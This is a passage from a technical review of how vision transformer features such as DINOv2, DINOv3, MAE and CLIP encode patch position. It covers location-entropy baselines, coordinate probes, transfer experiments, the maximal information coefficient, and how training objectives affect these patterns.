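The comparison before and after RASA is less vulnerable to this problem because the number of patches and clusters, and therefore the average cluster size, can stay the same. But the deletion may change how much cluster sizes vary, so comparing clusters of similar size is still useful.

### A shuffled-location baseline

The random wraparound shifts that gave a chance level for the variance share can also give one for $H_k$. Each of a few hundred repetitions keeps every patch's cluster assignment, randomly shifts each image's cluster map and recomputes $H_k$ for every cluster.

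The useful quantity is the difference

$$D_k = \overline{H_k^{\text{shuffled}}} - H_k$$

where the bar denotes the average over the shuffles. A cluster with no preferred location has a $D_k$ near zero, whatever its size. In the two COCO examples above, a cluster of average size with an entropy of 6.5 bits would have a $D_k$ of about 0.1 and 3.5 respectively.

Shifting whole maps is better than scattering each image's patches individually. Both give the same average entropy, but scattering breaks up connected regions and makes the range of shuffled values too narrow. For example, a cluster might consist of the sea in four photographs, with 100 neighbouring patches in each. If the four regions happen to overlap, the entropy is low by coincidence. Shifting whole maps reproduces such coincidences, but scattering patches almost never does, so scattering would make the real cluster look more significant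 than it is.

With 65,000 clusters, some will have unusually low entropy by chance, even against a good baseline. If the test flags every cluster whose entropy is lower than in 99% of its shuffles, it will flag about 650 clusters in a model with no positional pattern. The number of flagged clusters is evidence of a pattern only if it clearly exceeds 650.

### Content with a preferred location

The shuffle does not correct for photographer bias, because it also destroys the tendency of sky to appear at the top. A cluster that responds only to sky will therefore have a positive $D_k$. We can use human labels to estimate how large this effect can be. If the patches labelled "sky" are spread evenly over the top half of a 37 × 37 grid, their location entropy is 9.4 bits, so a sky cluster with the same entropy needs no positional explanation. A large cluster confined to 20 cells in one corner has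 an entropy of at most 4.3 bits, which is hard to attribute to sky.

Looking at the patches themselves also helps show whether position or content explains a cluster. Patches of grass, fabric and road in a corner cluster have little in common except their location, but if all the patches show the same watermark, content explains the cluster.

Mirroring the images provides a more objective check for left-right patterns. The cluster centres stay fixed, the mirrored images go through the model, and each new patch is assigned to the nearest centre. If a cluster responds to content, it will move to the other side with that content, but if it responds to position, it will stay in place and take in the patches whose content has moved there. This test suits the tyre clusters well because it would show whether the two groups differ in location or in the direction the tyres face.

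### The number of clusters changes the answer

The same features can give high or low entropies depending on $K$. For example, two materials might each be equally common in every cell of a 4 × 4 grid. One feature dimension is 0 for the first material and 10 for the second. Another rises evenly from 0 to 3 across the four columns.

With $K = 2$, k-means separates the materials, and both clusters have the maximum entropy of 4 bits. With $K = 8$, it divides each material into four columns, and each cluster has an entropy of 2 bits. The positional pattern is equally strong in both cases, but two clusters are too few to reveal it.

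A large $K$ makes the test sensitive to weak patterns, because k-means keeps splitting each type of content by whatever differences remain. This may be why DINOv2 has separate clusters for tyres on the left and right. A finding from 65,000 clusters therefore does not imply that position would affect a segmentation with 10 or 20 groups. Comparisons between models need the same $K$, the same images and the same scaling of feature dimensions, preferably at several values of $K$.

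### Clustering a single image

Software that segments images without labels often clusters the patches of one image at a time. Pawlowsky and colleagues did this with DINOv2, the denoised version of DINOv2, DINOv3 and two models they had retrained with ALiBi. For an image of bubbles and a micrograph of a eutectic steel alloy, a fine mixture of different solid phases, DINOv2 and its denoised version could split the image by position. Their clusters formed horizontal bands or rings around the centre, and the denoised version tended to produce bands. The ALiBi models' clusters did not form these patterns in the same images.

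Pawlowsky and colleagues chose these examples to demonstrate the problem, so the examples show that it can occur but not how often. On ordinary photographs, the models produced similar clusters. The comparison with ALiBi makes lighting a less likely explanation for the rings and bands, because a dark border or brightness gradient in the image would have been in every model's input.

The positional splits appeared even though the researchers had standardised all 384 feature dimensions, a step that weakens positional patterns in PCA maps. If four standardised channels contain the same ramp and the others vary independently, the ramp has a variance of 4 along one direction, compared with 1 in any direction unrelated to it. With two clusters, k-means tends to split the features along the direction of greatest variance, so it would follow the ramp. The content of a photograph usually makes many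 channels vary together and produces a direction with more variance than the ramp, but the content of a uniform micrograph may not.

Location entropy is of no use for a single image because each cell contributes exactly one patch. A cluster with $m$ members always scores $\log_2 m$ bits, whether it forms a ring or a random scatter. A better measure is the share of the variance in patches' vertical position that cluster membership explains. On a 4 × 4 grid with rows numbered 1 to 4 from the bottom, vertical position has a variance of 1.25. If one cluster fills the top half and another the bottom half, their mean positions are 3.5 and 1.5. The variance between clusters is then 1, so membership explains 80% of the total. If the two clusters form a checkerboard, their mean positions are equal and membership explains none of the variance.

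Detecting ring-shaped clusters requires measuring distance from the centre instead of height, because a ring and its interior have the same mean height. Rings are plausible in DINOv3 too, because *AutoRASOR* found that the model's edge patches resemble the edge patch used for comparison and its central patches resemble the central one. For either measure, shifting the cluster map with wraparound again gives the chance level, and using images of a uniform material keeps real objects from dominating the result.

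## Testing whether the pattern carries over from one image to another

Clusters that form bands or rings in a single micrograph could reflect its lighting. If position is the cause, the same pattern should appear at the same locations in an unrelated image. The simplest test is to correlate the feature maps of two images. But most published numbers come from coordinate probes, many of which were trained and scored on the same image.

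### Correlating two feature maps

Take two images $x$ and $y$ of the same size with unrelated content, and let $\mu$ be the mean feature over a large set of images. The correlation between their maps is

$$\rho(x,y) = \frac{\sum_i (f_i(x)-\mu)\cdot(f_i(y)-\mu)}{\sqrt{\sum_i \|f_i(x)-\mu\|^2\,\sum_i \|f_i(y)-\mu\|^2}}$$

Each term compares a patch of $x$ with the patch at the same location in $y$, so a pattern tied to location raises $\rho$. Content can also raise it by coincidence. Applying the random wraparound shifts described earlier to one of the two maps gives a baseline. The correlation between the aligned maps should be clearly higher than the correlations after shifting.

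Averaged over many pairs, this test gives the variance share of position. The derivation starts from the three-part split in *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers*, $f_i(x) - \mu = m_i + r_i(x)$, where $m_i$ is the positional mean and $r_i(x)$ the remainder. Multiplying out gives

$$(f_i(x)-\mu)\cdot(f_i(y)-\mu) = \|m_i\|^2 + m_i\cdot r_i(y) + r_i(x)\cdot m_i + r_i(x)\cdot r_i(y)$$

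At every location the remainders average to zero over images, so the two middle terms vanish on average. The last term vanishes too, because $x$ and $y$ are independent draws and the average of the product is then the product of the averages. That leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (f_i(x)-\mu)\cdot(f_i(y)-\mu)\Big] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i\|m_i\|^2 = V_{\text{pos}}$$

and dividing by $V_{\text{total}}$ gives the variance share $S$. The correlation $\rho$ of a single pair divides by the variance of those two images instead, so its average is close to $S$ only if the images have similar variances.

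In the earlier example with two locations and three images, subtracting the overall mean of 2 leaves the values (1, −1), (3, −3) and (2, −2). The three pairs of images have average products of 3, 2 and 6, with a mean of 3.67. The total variance is 28/6, or 4.67, so the share is 0.79. The uncorrected share was 0.86 because it also included the product of each image with itself. In general, if $S$ is the uncorrected share, averaging over all pairs of $M$ images gives $(MS-1)/(M-1)$, which is the earlier chance correction with $c = 1/M$. This formula avoids computing half a million pairs for a thousand images.

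The correlations for individual pairs are still worth plotting, because the average can hide a ramp that flips between images. Suppose the ramp described earlier accounts for 30% of the variance in each image. Pairs then have correlations of about +0.3 or −0.3, in equal numbers, so the average is zero. A model without a ramp has the same average, but its correlations all lie near zero.

Pairing different kinds of image also reduces photographer bias. If $x$ is a landscape and $y$ is a micrograph of a uniform material, the sky at the top of $x$ has no counterpart in $y$. The sky can affect the average only if the model's own positional pattern lies along the same feature directions as sky.

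### Centring each image separately

Two photographs of the sea have similar features almost everywhere, so their maps correlate strongly even if the model has no positional pattern. The shuffled maps reveal this problem because they correlate just as strongly. Subtracting each image's mean feature avoids it.

This step does not change the positional means, because they sum to zero over the grid. The average product is therefore still $V_{\text{pos}}$, but the total variance shrinks. In the earlier example with 10, 50 and 40 units of variance, the average correlation would rise from about 0.10 to 0.20, as the variance share does.

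Centring also simplifies the baseline. The correlation between two centred maps averages exactly zero over all possible wraparound shifts, so the shuffles are needed only to estimate how much it varies around zero by chance.

### The coordinate-probe protocol

Pawlowsky and colleagues measure positional patterns with linear regression. Their procedure is:

1. Resize a micrograph so that its longer side is 1,024 pixels, crop it to a central square and compute the patch features.
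2. Define a target value for each patch, such as a ramp from 0 at the left edge to 1 at the right. Other targets rise from top to bottom, along the diagonal or outwards from the centre.
3. Pick about 2.5% of the patches at random and fit a linear regression that predicts the target from their features.
4. Predict the target for the remaining patches and compute $R^2$ on those alone.
5. Repeat with six random selections of patches per image, and average over 100 micrographs.

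Each model's single score, such as the 0.86 given earlier for the small DINOv2, comes from predicting the horizontal and vertical coordinates together. Penalising large weights made little difference to the scores, and a small neural network showed the same trends as the linear probe.

As a control, they replaced the ramp with random noise, and all three models they tried scored low. This rules out some mistakes, such as scoring a probe on its own training patches, but the ramp scores could still come from content. Neighbouring patches have unrelated values in a noise target, so smooth content can't predict them any better than position can. A stricter control would use a smooth random target, such as a few broad hills in random places, with a new one generated for each image. A high score on that target would mean that an image's content is enough to reconstruct almost any smooth map.

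### Why a high score on one image is not enough

The probe has many more weights than training patches, so infinitely many sets of weights fit those patches perfectly. Standard software returns the set with the smallest norm, which is a weighted sum of the training patches' features and so depends on what those patches show. The held-out patches come from the same image and may show much the same things.

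When the training and held-out patches come from the same image, a probe can predict position from content that varies smoothly. If a random 2.5% of patches are used for training, a held-out patch is on average only about three patches away from the nearest training patch. If the texture changes slowly across the image, the held-out patch resembles its nearest training patches, and the probe gives it a similar coordinate. A gradual change in brightness from left to right would be an even better cue to position.

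Pawlowsky and colleagues partly address this by withholding whole regions of the image instead of scattered patches. The scores did not change significantly, so similarity between nearby patches is unlikely to explain them. But a brightness gradient across the whole image would continue into the withheld region, so this check cannot rule out that explanation.

Scoring the probe on a mirrored copy of its training image would show more clearly whether it relies on position or content. A probe that predicts the horizontal coordinate perfectly on the original image would still have an $R^2$ of 1 on the mirrored copy if it relies on position. If it relies on content, its $R^2$ would drop to −3, because it would predict $1-u$ wherever the true coordinate is $u$.

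### Moving the probe to another image

The most direct published evidence is a transfer experiment in the supplement to Pawlowsky and colleagues' paper. They trained a probe on one randomly chosen micrograph and applied it, without refitting, to a different micrograph or a photograph of an everyday texture. They averaged the scores over 100 random samples.

| Model | Same micrograph | Another micrograph | Texture photograph |
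|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 Small | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| DINOv2 Small, retrained with ALiBi | 0.00 | −0.71 | −0.56 |

A DINOv2 probe predicts position in an image it has never seen, even one of a completely different kind. The lighting of the training micrograph cannot explain this, because the second image has its own lighting. The procedure also does not produce high transfer scores by itself. When the same procedure was applied to the ALiBi model, the probes did no better than guessing the centre on their own micrographs and much worse on other images.

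Many micrographs have an information bar at the bottom, which is a possible confound. Cropping a landscape image to its central square removes the sides but not the bottom, so a probe could learn to recognise the bar and find it in another micrograph. However, texture photographs have no such bar, and the score on those was still 0.49.

A constant error in the predicted coordinates lowers $R^2$, so the drop from 0.80 to 0.59 does not mean that a quarter of the pattern is specific to the image. Evenly spaced coordinates between 0 and 1 have a variance of only 1/12. If the probe placed every patch of the new image too far right and too far down by 13% of the image's width, $R^2$ would fall by 0.2 from that shift alone. Such a shift is quite likely, since the average feature differs from one image to the next. Centring each image's features before training and testing would remove most of it.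 Reporting the correlation between predicted and true coordinates alongside $R^2$ would show how much of the drop comes from shifts and changes of scale.

### Training one probe on many images

A probe trained on thousands of images can succeed only by using something the images share, whereas one trained on a single image must then be tested on others. The larger training set also gives the probe far more training patches than weights.

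This design comes from work on convolutional networks, an older kind of image model that applies the same small filters everywhere and has no position encoding. In *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) trained a small position-predicting layer on features from about 10,500 photographs. They tested it on a separate set of photographs and on black, white and noise images. For ResNet-152, when the target was a left-to-right ramp, the rank correlation between predicted and true position was 0.93 on the photographs and between 0.97 and 0.99 on the artificial images. The layer could therefore predict position without image content. The network's position signal came from zero-padding, the border of zeros that convolutional networks usually add around the image.

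Islam and colleagues also trained the layer on raw pixels, without a network. On photographs, the correlation was 0.01 for the horizontal ramp and 0.13 for the vertical one. This difference fits photographer bias, since brightness differs more between top and bottom than between left and right. But a single layer cannot recognise sky or grass, so 0.13 is probably an underestimate of how much image content can contribute.

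For vision transformers, the closest equivalent is a classifier that predicts a patch's exact location. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) used one to study high-norm tokens. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with more models. Its classifiers were trained on features from ImageNet's training photographs and tested on features from its validation photographs.

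For the small DINOv2, the classifier found the exact patch 28% of the time and was off by 1.07 patches on average. These figures leave out the 2% of patch features with the largest norms. Always guessing the centre gives an average error of 14.15 patches. That error corresponds to a 37 × 37 grid, where a random guess would be right 0.07% of the time.

Photographer bias cannot produce this precision. Recognising a patch as sky suggests that it is in the upper half of the image, but that still leaves nearly 700 possible locations. A linear classifier trained on many images can be this accurate only if the positional means differ between locations. Unlike a coordinate probe, the classifier has separate weights for every location, so it can use lattices and rings as well as ramps. Its accuracy is therefore evidence of a fixed pattern, but not of a ramp in particular.

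### Ramp channels

Individual channels partly explain the transfer scores. Pawlowsky and colleagues repeated their probe with one feature dimension at a time and averaged the scores over the micrographs. In the small DINOv2, a few channels scored much higher than the rest. The values of these ramp channels rise steadily across the image, either along a diagonal or outwards from the centre, and the maps of the highest-scoring ones look alike in unrelated images. The same channels stood out on the texture photographs. MAE also has ramp channels, so they are not specific to DINO's training.

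A single-channel probe has only two weights, a slope and a constant, so a few dozen training patches are enough to fit it with little risk of overfitting. One of the 384 channels could still predict position well in any given image by chance, but it would not be the same channel in image after image.

Averaging single-channel scores does not show whether a channel keeps the same direction across images. The regression is fitted separately to each image, so a channel that rises to the right in one image and to the left in the next scores well in both. Recording the sign of the slope would reveal the reversal. For DINOv2, the published maps and the transfer scores both suggest that the direction is stable, because a probe that relied on a flipping channel would give reversed coordinates in half of all new images.

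### Removing the strongest channels

Setting a few ramp channels to zero is not enough to remove the positional information from the small DINOv2. When Pawlowsky and colleagues zeroed its four most positional channels, the probe's score fell only from 0.86 to 0.84 on micrographs, from 0.71 to 0.67 on textures and from 0.89 to 0.88 on noise. Position can evidently be read from many other channels.

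This is compatible with Fel and colleagues' finding that the positional vectors of the Base DINOv2 occupy about two dimensions in the last layers. A channel is one axis of the feature space, and a ramp can lie along a direction that combines all the axes. If a ramp were spread equally over 384 channels, zeroing four of them would remove about 1% of its variance, whereas deleting that one direction would remove all of it.

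When Venkataramanan and colleagues delete such directions with RASA, new predictors of position typically stop improving within nine rounds. This suggests that more than two directions can be used to predict position, although some of those found in later rounds may hold image content.

As with the denoiser, the small drop in $R^2$ is a poor measure of how much of the pattern's variance was removed. Suppose each of four channels contains a ramp with a variance of 20 and unrelated variation with the same variance. Another 200 channels each contain the same ramp with a variance of only 0.1, plus unrelated variation with a variance of 1. If the unrelated variation is independent between channels, an ideal probe scores 0.96 with all the channels and 0.95 without the strong four, even though zeroing those four removes 80% of the ramp's variance. Clustering or PCA, which respond to variance, could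 therefore improve a lot while the probe's score barely changed. Computing the variance share before and after zeroing would show whether this happens in DINOv2.

### Similarity to edge and centre patches

The averaged similarity maps in *AutoRASOR* offer evidence about DINOv3 that does not depend on a probe. The edge and centre effects described earlier are weakest in layer 5, the earliest of the five layers mapped, so the system uses features from that layer.

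Since each map compares patches with a reference patch in the same image, it mixes two effects. After subtraction of the overall mean, the average product of the features at locations $i$ and $j$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f_i(x)-\mu)\cdot(f_j(x)-\mu)\big] = m_i\cdot m_j + \mathbb{E}\big[r_i(x)\cdot r_j(x)\big]$$

The last term is the ordinary similarity between neighbouring patches, which averaging does not remove. It may also grow with depth, because attention gives neighbouring patches more and more shared context. The trend across layers is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears.

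Simply taking the reference patch from a different micrograph would fix this, because the remainders would then be independent and only $m_i\cdot m_j$ would be left. The keypoint maps of Cuttano and colleagues already compare patches between images in this way. The *AutoRASOR* maps could also be informative at long distances. If the edge patch were more similar to the opposite edge than to the centre, closeness could not be the reason, because the opposite edge is farther away.

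## How the pattern differs between training objectives

The strongest evidence so far comes from DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn without labels. Most models that learn from labels or captions score far lower on the coordinate probe, yet several of them have visible artifacts. Comparing training objectives therefore requires knowing which property of a pattern each test measures, and whether papers that use the same model name tested the same model.

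### Probe scores for eleven models

Pawlowsky and colleagues ran the coordinate probe from the previous section on eleven models. The table gives the scores from the November 2026 version of their paper, sorted by the micrograph column, and uses the paper's "supervised" labels.

| Model | Size | Position encoding | Supervised | Micrographs | Textures | White noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | Small+ | RoPE | No | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
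| DINOv2 | Small | Learned | No | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| MAE | Base | Sine-cosine | No | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| SAM | 256 output features | Learned | Yes | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| DINOv2 | Base | Learned | No | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| DINO | Base | Learned | No | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| DINO | Small | Learned | No | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| DeiT | Base | Learned | Yes | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| CLIP | Base | Learned | Yes | 0.12 | 0.03 | −0.06 |
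| EVA-02 | Base | RoPE | Yes | 0.09 | −0.23 | −0.10 |
| Supervised ViT | Base | Learned | Yes | 0.07 | −0.01 | −0.05 |

The models fall into two clear groups on micrographs, with no scores between 0.21 and 0.66. Small differences within the upper group mean little, because the small DINOv2 scored 0.86 here but 0.80 on micrographs from the same collection in the transfer experiment. MAE, SAM and the Base DINOv2 are therefore effectively tied.

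The noise column is a useful check because noise contains no content from which a probe could infer position. DINOv2, DINOv3 and SAM score higher on noise than on micrographs. Pawlowsky and colleagues suggest that the positional part is stronger, or less mixed with content, on images unlike the training data. This explanation does not fit DINO and MAE, whose scores drop on noise, from 0.71 to 0.52 for the Base DINO and from 0.79 to 0.70 for MAE. Gradients in the micrographs may have raised those two models' micrograph scores, or their response to random pixels may partly hide the ramp. DeiT drops from 0.21 to 0.01, so its micrograph score is weak evidence of any positional pattern.

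A model with a high probe score may still be worth using. Pawlowsky and colleagues segmented several battery micrographs from the same few labels, using features from DINO, DINOv2, MAE, the supervised ViT, SAM, CLIP and their own ALiBi version of DINOv2. With these features alone, self-supervised models did better than supervised ones despite their positional patterns, which Pawlowsky and colleagues attribute to richer features. When the classifier also received the output of simple image filters, such as blurs and edge detectors, the models with lower probe scores did better. The ALiBi model did best in both cases.

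### What a low score leaves open

A probe that trains on a few dozen patches can miss a weak pattern. To see how weak, take a made-up model with $d$ feature dimensions, each containing unrelated variation with a variance of 1. Add a ramp with variance $A$ along a single direction. If the number of training patches $n$ is much smaller than $d$, the expected score on held-out patches is roughly

$$R^2 \approx 1 - \left(\frac{d}{An+d}\right)^2 - \frac{n}{An+d}$$

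The first subtracted term arises because the probe's predictions stay too close to the mean, and the second because unrelated variation adds random errors. For 768 dimensions and 50 training patches, this gives:

| Ramp variance $A$ | Share of total variance | Score with 50 training patches | Score with unlimited training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.3% | 0.59 | 0.91 |
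| 50 | 6% | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 200 | 21% | 0.99 | 0.995 |

Real features are more complicated than this example, because content concentrates in some directions and the ramp may lie along more than one. But the example shows that features can score near 0.07, as the supervised ViT's do, and still contain a ramp that a probe trained on many images would easily detect.

*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* reports such a probe for a similar model, a location classifier trained on features from thousands of photographs. In the deepest layers of both the supervised ViT and DINOv2, the classifier was still right about 20% of the time. A random guess among the supervised ViT's 196 positions would be right 0.5% of the time. The supervised model's final features therefore do contain positional information, but either there is too little for a probe trained on 50 patches to detect,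 or it is in a form that a linear regression cannot use.

### The maximal information coefficient

Yang and colleagues measured the link between features and position with the maximal information coefficient (MIC), which also responds to relationships that are not straight lines. For one feature channel and one coordinate, it works as follows:

1. Plot the channel's value against the coordinate, with one point per patch.
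2. Divide the plot into $a$ intervals along one axis and $b$ along the other, and count the points in each cell.
3. From the counts, compute the mutual information $I$, the number of bits that the interval on one axis reveals about the interval on the other.
4. Divide by $\log_2 \min(a,b)$, the largest value $I$ could take, which puts the result between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat for other divisions and keep the highest result.

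$$\mathrm{MIC}(X;Y) = \max_{ab<B} \frac{I(X;Y)}{\log_2 \min(a,b)}$$

The limit $B$ prevents a division so fine that every point has its own cell. Yang and colleagues set it to $(H \times W)^{0.6}$, which is about 76 cells for a grid of 37 × 37 patches.

A feature has hundreds of channels, and MIC compares only two numbers at a time. According to their appendix, Yang and colleagues take the highest MIC of any channel with the horizontal coordinate, do the same for the vertical one, and average the two:

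$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\max_c \mathrm{MIC}(f_c, x) + \max_c \mathrm{MIC}(f_c, y)\Big)$$

This score depends only on the best channel for each coordinate, so a model with one perfect ramp channel per coordinate scores as high as one in which every channel is a ramp. A ramp spread thinly over all the channels may score low. The coordinate probe instead combines all the channels.

Yang and colleagues applied the measure to 100 random ImageNet photographs, before and after using shifted crops to separate the features into an artifact field and a content field.

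| Features | DINOv2 | DeiT III | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw features | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Artifact field | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Content field | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

In all three models, the content field depends less on position than the raw features do, as it should if the separation works. The drop is large for DINOv2 and DeiT III but only 0.03 for CLIP. Yang and colleagues write that the artifact field has the strongest link to position, which is true of DINOv2 and CLIP but not of DeiT III.

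Photographer bias probably explains some of the link between raw features and position, because picking the best of 768 channels favours any channel that responds to content usually found in one part of the image. It could also explain part of the 0.22 score that remains in DINOv2's content field, which is twice the score of CLIP's raw features. Repeating the measurement on noise or uniform micrographs would remove this ambiguity.

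### Visible artifacts with low scores

MIC and the coordinate probe rank the models in the same order, with DINOv2 first, a DeiT model second and CLIP last. The PCA maps do not fit this order, since those for DeiT III, CLIP and EVA-02 all have noticeable artifacts.

Part of the disagreement is only apparent, because Pawlowsky and colleagues tested DeiT, whereas Yang and colleagues tested DeiT III, a later model with a different training recipe. DeiT's probe score of 0.21 is therefore weak evidence about the artifacts of DeiT III. Other model names are also ambiguous. According to Yang and colleagues' list of checkpoints, their CLIP had further training on ImageNet labels, and their EVA-02 is a version trained to match images with text. Their main DINOv2 has no registers, while the one in the probe table does.

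The shape of the pattern also matters, because a repeating grid may not predict a coordinate linearly. Suppose a map has eight columns, numbered 0 to 7, and a channel alternates between 0 and 1 from one column to the next. These stripes are obvious in the map and depend entirely on position, so their MIC with the column number is 1. Yet a linear regression on this channel explains only 5% of the variance in column number, because even and odd columns have nearly the same average position.

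Wider stripes predict the column better. Stripes two columns wide explain 19% of the variance, and stripes four columns wide explain 76%, because they separate the left half from the right. If stripes of all three widths occur in separate channels, the regression predicts the column perfectly, because together they give the binary digits of the column's number. A low probe score is therefore consistent with a fine lattice that repeats at one scale, but not with strong patterns at many scales.

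MIC can miss patterns that depend on the row and column together. In a checkerboard, for example, every row and column contains equal numbers of light and dark patches, so neither coordinate alone predicts the colour, and the MIC is 0 for both. Scattered stray patches also depend on both coordinates, which could explain why CLIP scores only 0.11 although its artifacts are visible. A map of the positional means, or location entropy with enough clusters, would detect a checkerboard.

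DINO and MAE show the reverse, with high probe scores but very few visible artifacts. Yang and colleagues say these models' artifact fields mostly contain patterns that vary smoothly, which fits the earlier explanation of why the maps and the probe disagree.

Denoising mostly helped the models that scored lower to begin with, so the gains are not a reliable way to rank the models by their positional patterns. With Yang and colleagues' trained denoiser, the segmentation score on VOC2012 rose by 3.2 points for DINO, 2.7 for DeiT III, 1.6 for EVA-02 and 1.2 for both CLIP and DINOv2. The models are listed here from lowest to highest score before denoising. The weaker models had more to gain from an extra trained layer, whatever their positional pattern.

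### Strong in the probe, weak in matching

DINOv2's positional pattern looks strong when measured with the probe but weak in the similarity maps of Cuttano and colleagues. Their DINOv2 maps mostly lack the false matches at the original point's coordinates that are prominent in DINOv3, and removing the noise directions improved DINOv2's matching score by only 0.3 points. A probe measures whether position can be recovered from the features, and it can do this by giving a high weight to a direction with little variance and ignoring the rest. Cosine similarity weights every direction by its variance, so a pattern affects matching only if it is large compared with the image content.

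The made-up 768-dimensional model shows how much the two measures can differ. At the ends of an evenly spaced ramp, the squared ramp component is three times its average. We can compare a patch at the left edge with two patches in another image. One is also at the left edge but has unrelated content, while the other is at the right edge and shares half of the first patch's content.

| Ramp variance $A$ | Probe score | Similarity to the unrelated patch at the same edge | Similarity to the related patch at the opposite edge |
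|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.93 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 200 | 0.99 | 0.44 | −0.16 |

The original patch correctly matches the related patch with the weaker ramp but matches the wrong patch with the stronger one, even though the probe score barely rises. Because $R^2$ cannot exceed 1, large differences in a pattern's strength produce only small differences in score near the top of the scale.

The results of the two tests are therefore more consistent than they first appear. Both show a stronger pattern in DINOv3 than in DINOv2, and the difference in strength may be larger than the probe scores of 0.97 and 0.86 suggest. In the single-ramp case used earlier for the denoiser, these scores correspond to ramp-to-noise variance ratios of about 32 for DINOv3 and 6 for the small DINOv2.

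### Does self-supervision preserve position?

Pawlowsky and colleagues read their probe table as support for a claim in *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* that self-supervised models preserve positional information more strongly than supervised ones. The original claim is based on one model of each kind, the supervised ViT and a Base DINOv2, which differ in training data, patch size and use of registers as well as in objective. DINOv2's advantage in the location classifier also appeared mainly in layers 5 to 8 and was gone by the deepest layers. The probe table adds more models and shows a large difference in how easily a linear probe can recover position from the final output.

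The most closely matched models in that table are DINO and DeiT at Base size. Both use learned position vectors, train on ImageNet-1K (about 1.3 million photographs), and apply their training loss to a summary of the whole image, not to individual patches. The main difference is that DINO learns to match the output of a teacher network, while DeiT learns to predict a class label, although the two also crop and alter their training images differently. DINO scores 0.71 and DeiT 0.21, which is the best evidence in the table that the objective matters.

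#### SAM

SAM was trained on object outlines, yet it scores 0.77. Its encoder started from an MAE model, so the pattern could be left over from self-supervised training. Pawlowsky and colleagues also suggest that SAM may need position because it makes a prediction for every part of the image, whereas most of the other supervised models produce one answer for the whole image.

The noise scores make it less likely that SAM's positional pattern is purely left over from MAE pretraining. SAM scores 0.91 on noise and MAE only 0.70, so something after the MAE stage seems to have made position easier to decode, at least on that input. The cause may be the labels, but it could also be the attention windows and relative position biases in SAM's encoder, which the plain MAE lacks.

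The idea that patch-level tasks preserve position has exceptions too. DINO has only a whole-image objective but scores 0.71. EVA-02 learns by predicting features for individual hidden patches but scores 0.09.

#### EVA-02

Whether EVA-02 counts as supervised is debatable. Its pretraining uses no labels directly, and filling in hidden patches is normally a self-supervised task. But the features it predicts come from CLIP, which learned from captions, so EVA-02 is indirectly trained with human supervision. If EVA-02 moves to the self-supervised group, that group's scores range from 0.09 to 0.97, and each group has a clear exception.

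A model's teacher may matter more than whether the model is labelled supervised or self-supervised. CLIP's own probe score is only 0.12, and Yang and colleagues find that its artifacts resemble EVA-02's, especially in the later layers, although the two models encode position differently. If a student copies its teacher's pattern, EVA-02 and CLIP are not independent examples of supervised training. The five DINO-family rows are not independent either, so the table has only two separate lines of self-supervised models, DINO and MAE.

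#### Hidden patches and whole images

Self-supervised models also differ among themselves. Yu and colleagues compared ten models at Base size by sorting the patches of COCO-Stuff photographs into 27 clusters and measuring how much a patch's cluster reveals about its location. Their measure, normalised mutual information, is closely related to location entropy. For images of equal size,

$$\mathrm{NMI} = \frac{1}{H(C)} \sum_k P(k)\,\big(\log_2 N - H_k\big)$$

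where $P(k)$ is the share of patches in cluster $k$, $H_k$ its location entropy, $N$ the number of locations and $H(C)$ the entropy of the cluster sizes. The sum is the average number of bits by which the clusters fall short of an even spread. If each of 27 equally common clusters covered exactly half of the grid, the sum would be 1 bit, $H(C)$ would be 4.75 bits and the NMI would be 0.21.

Yu and colleagues also computed this measure for the human labels, which gives a baseline for photographer bias. They compared the keys of MAE, DINO, iBOT, DINOv2 and DINOv3. iBOT is a forerunner of DINOv2 that adds hidden patches to DINO's objective. All five models exceeded the baseline, but the effect was strong in the four that learn by filling in hidden patches and much weaker in DINO. In MAE, for instance, the bottom-left corner of every image fell into the same cluster. The comparison used each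 model's best layer for segmentation, so it does not compare the models at equal depths.

DINO and iBOT are also fairly closely matched, since both use ImageNet-1K and learned position vectors. The difference between them suggests that training with hidden patches strengthens the positional pattern in the keys. This is plausible because filling in a missing patch requires information about its position.

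Yet DINO's output scores 0.71 on the probe, close to MAE's 0.79. Here too, the measures differ in what they detect, because the 27 clusters reflect only the strongest sources of variation, while the probe can use weak ones. The clusters also come from keys, not patch features. Yu and colleagues found much weaker positional effects in the patch features of most models, though iBOT still had a vehicle-like cluster that kept appearing at the lower centre of unrelated photographs.

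#### Separating the objective from everything else

Outside these few pairs, models with different objectives also differ in other ways. Across the three versions of DINO, the probe score of the small models rises from 0.66 to 0.86 and then 0.97. But the training set also grows from 1.3 million images to 142 million and then 1.7 billion, the objective adds prediction of hidden patches and then Gram anchoring, and the position encoding changes from learned vectors to RoPE. Any of these changes could have raised the score. A large training set alone is not enough for a high score, since CLIP models train on hundreds of millions of images or more and CLIP scores 0.12.

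The table supports a narrower claim than the original, which is that the DINO and MAE models have smooth positional patterns that a linear probe can read from a few dozen patches, and most of the label- and caption-trained models tested do not. The location classifier still found some positional information in a supervised ViT, so supervised training does not necessarily remove it. Pawlowsky and colleagues say they cannot yet explain why self-supervision would produce the difference.

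A direct test would keep the architecture, training images and position encoding the same and change only the objective. A test needing less compute would continue training the Base MAE on ImageNet labels and repeat the probe at intervals. If the score fell from 0.79 towards DeiT's 0.21, label training would be weakening the ramps. If it stayed high, the more likely explanation for the low scores of supervised models would be that ramps never formed in them.

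## Model size and high-norm tokens

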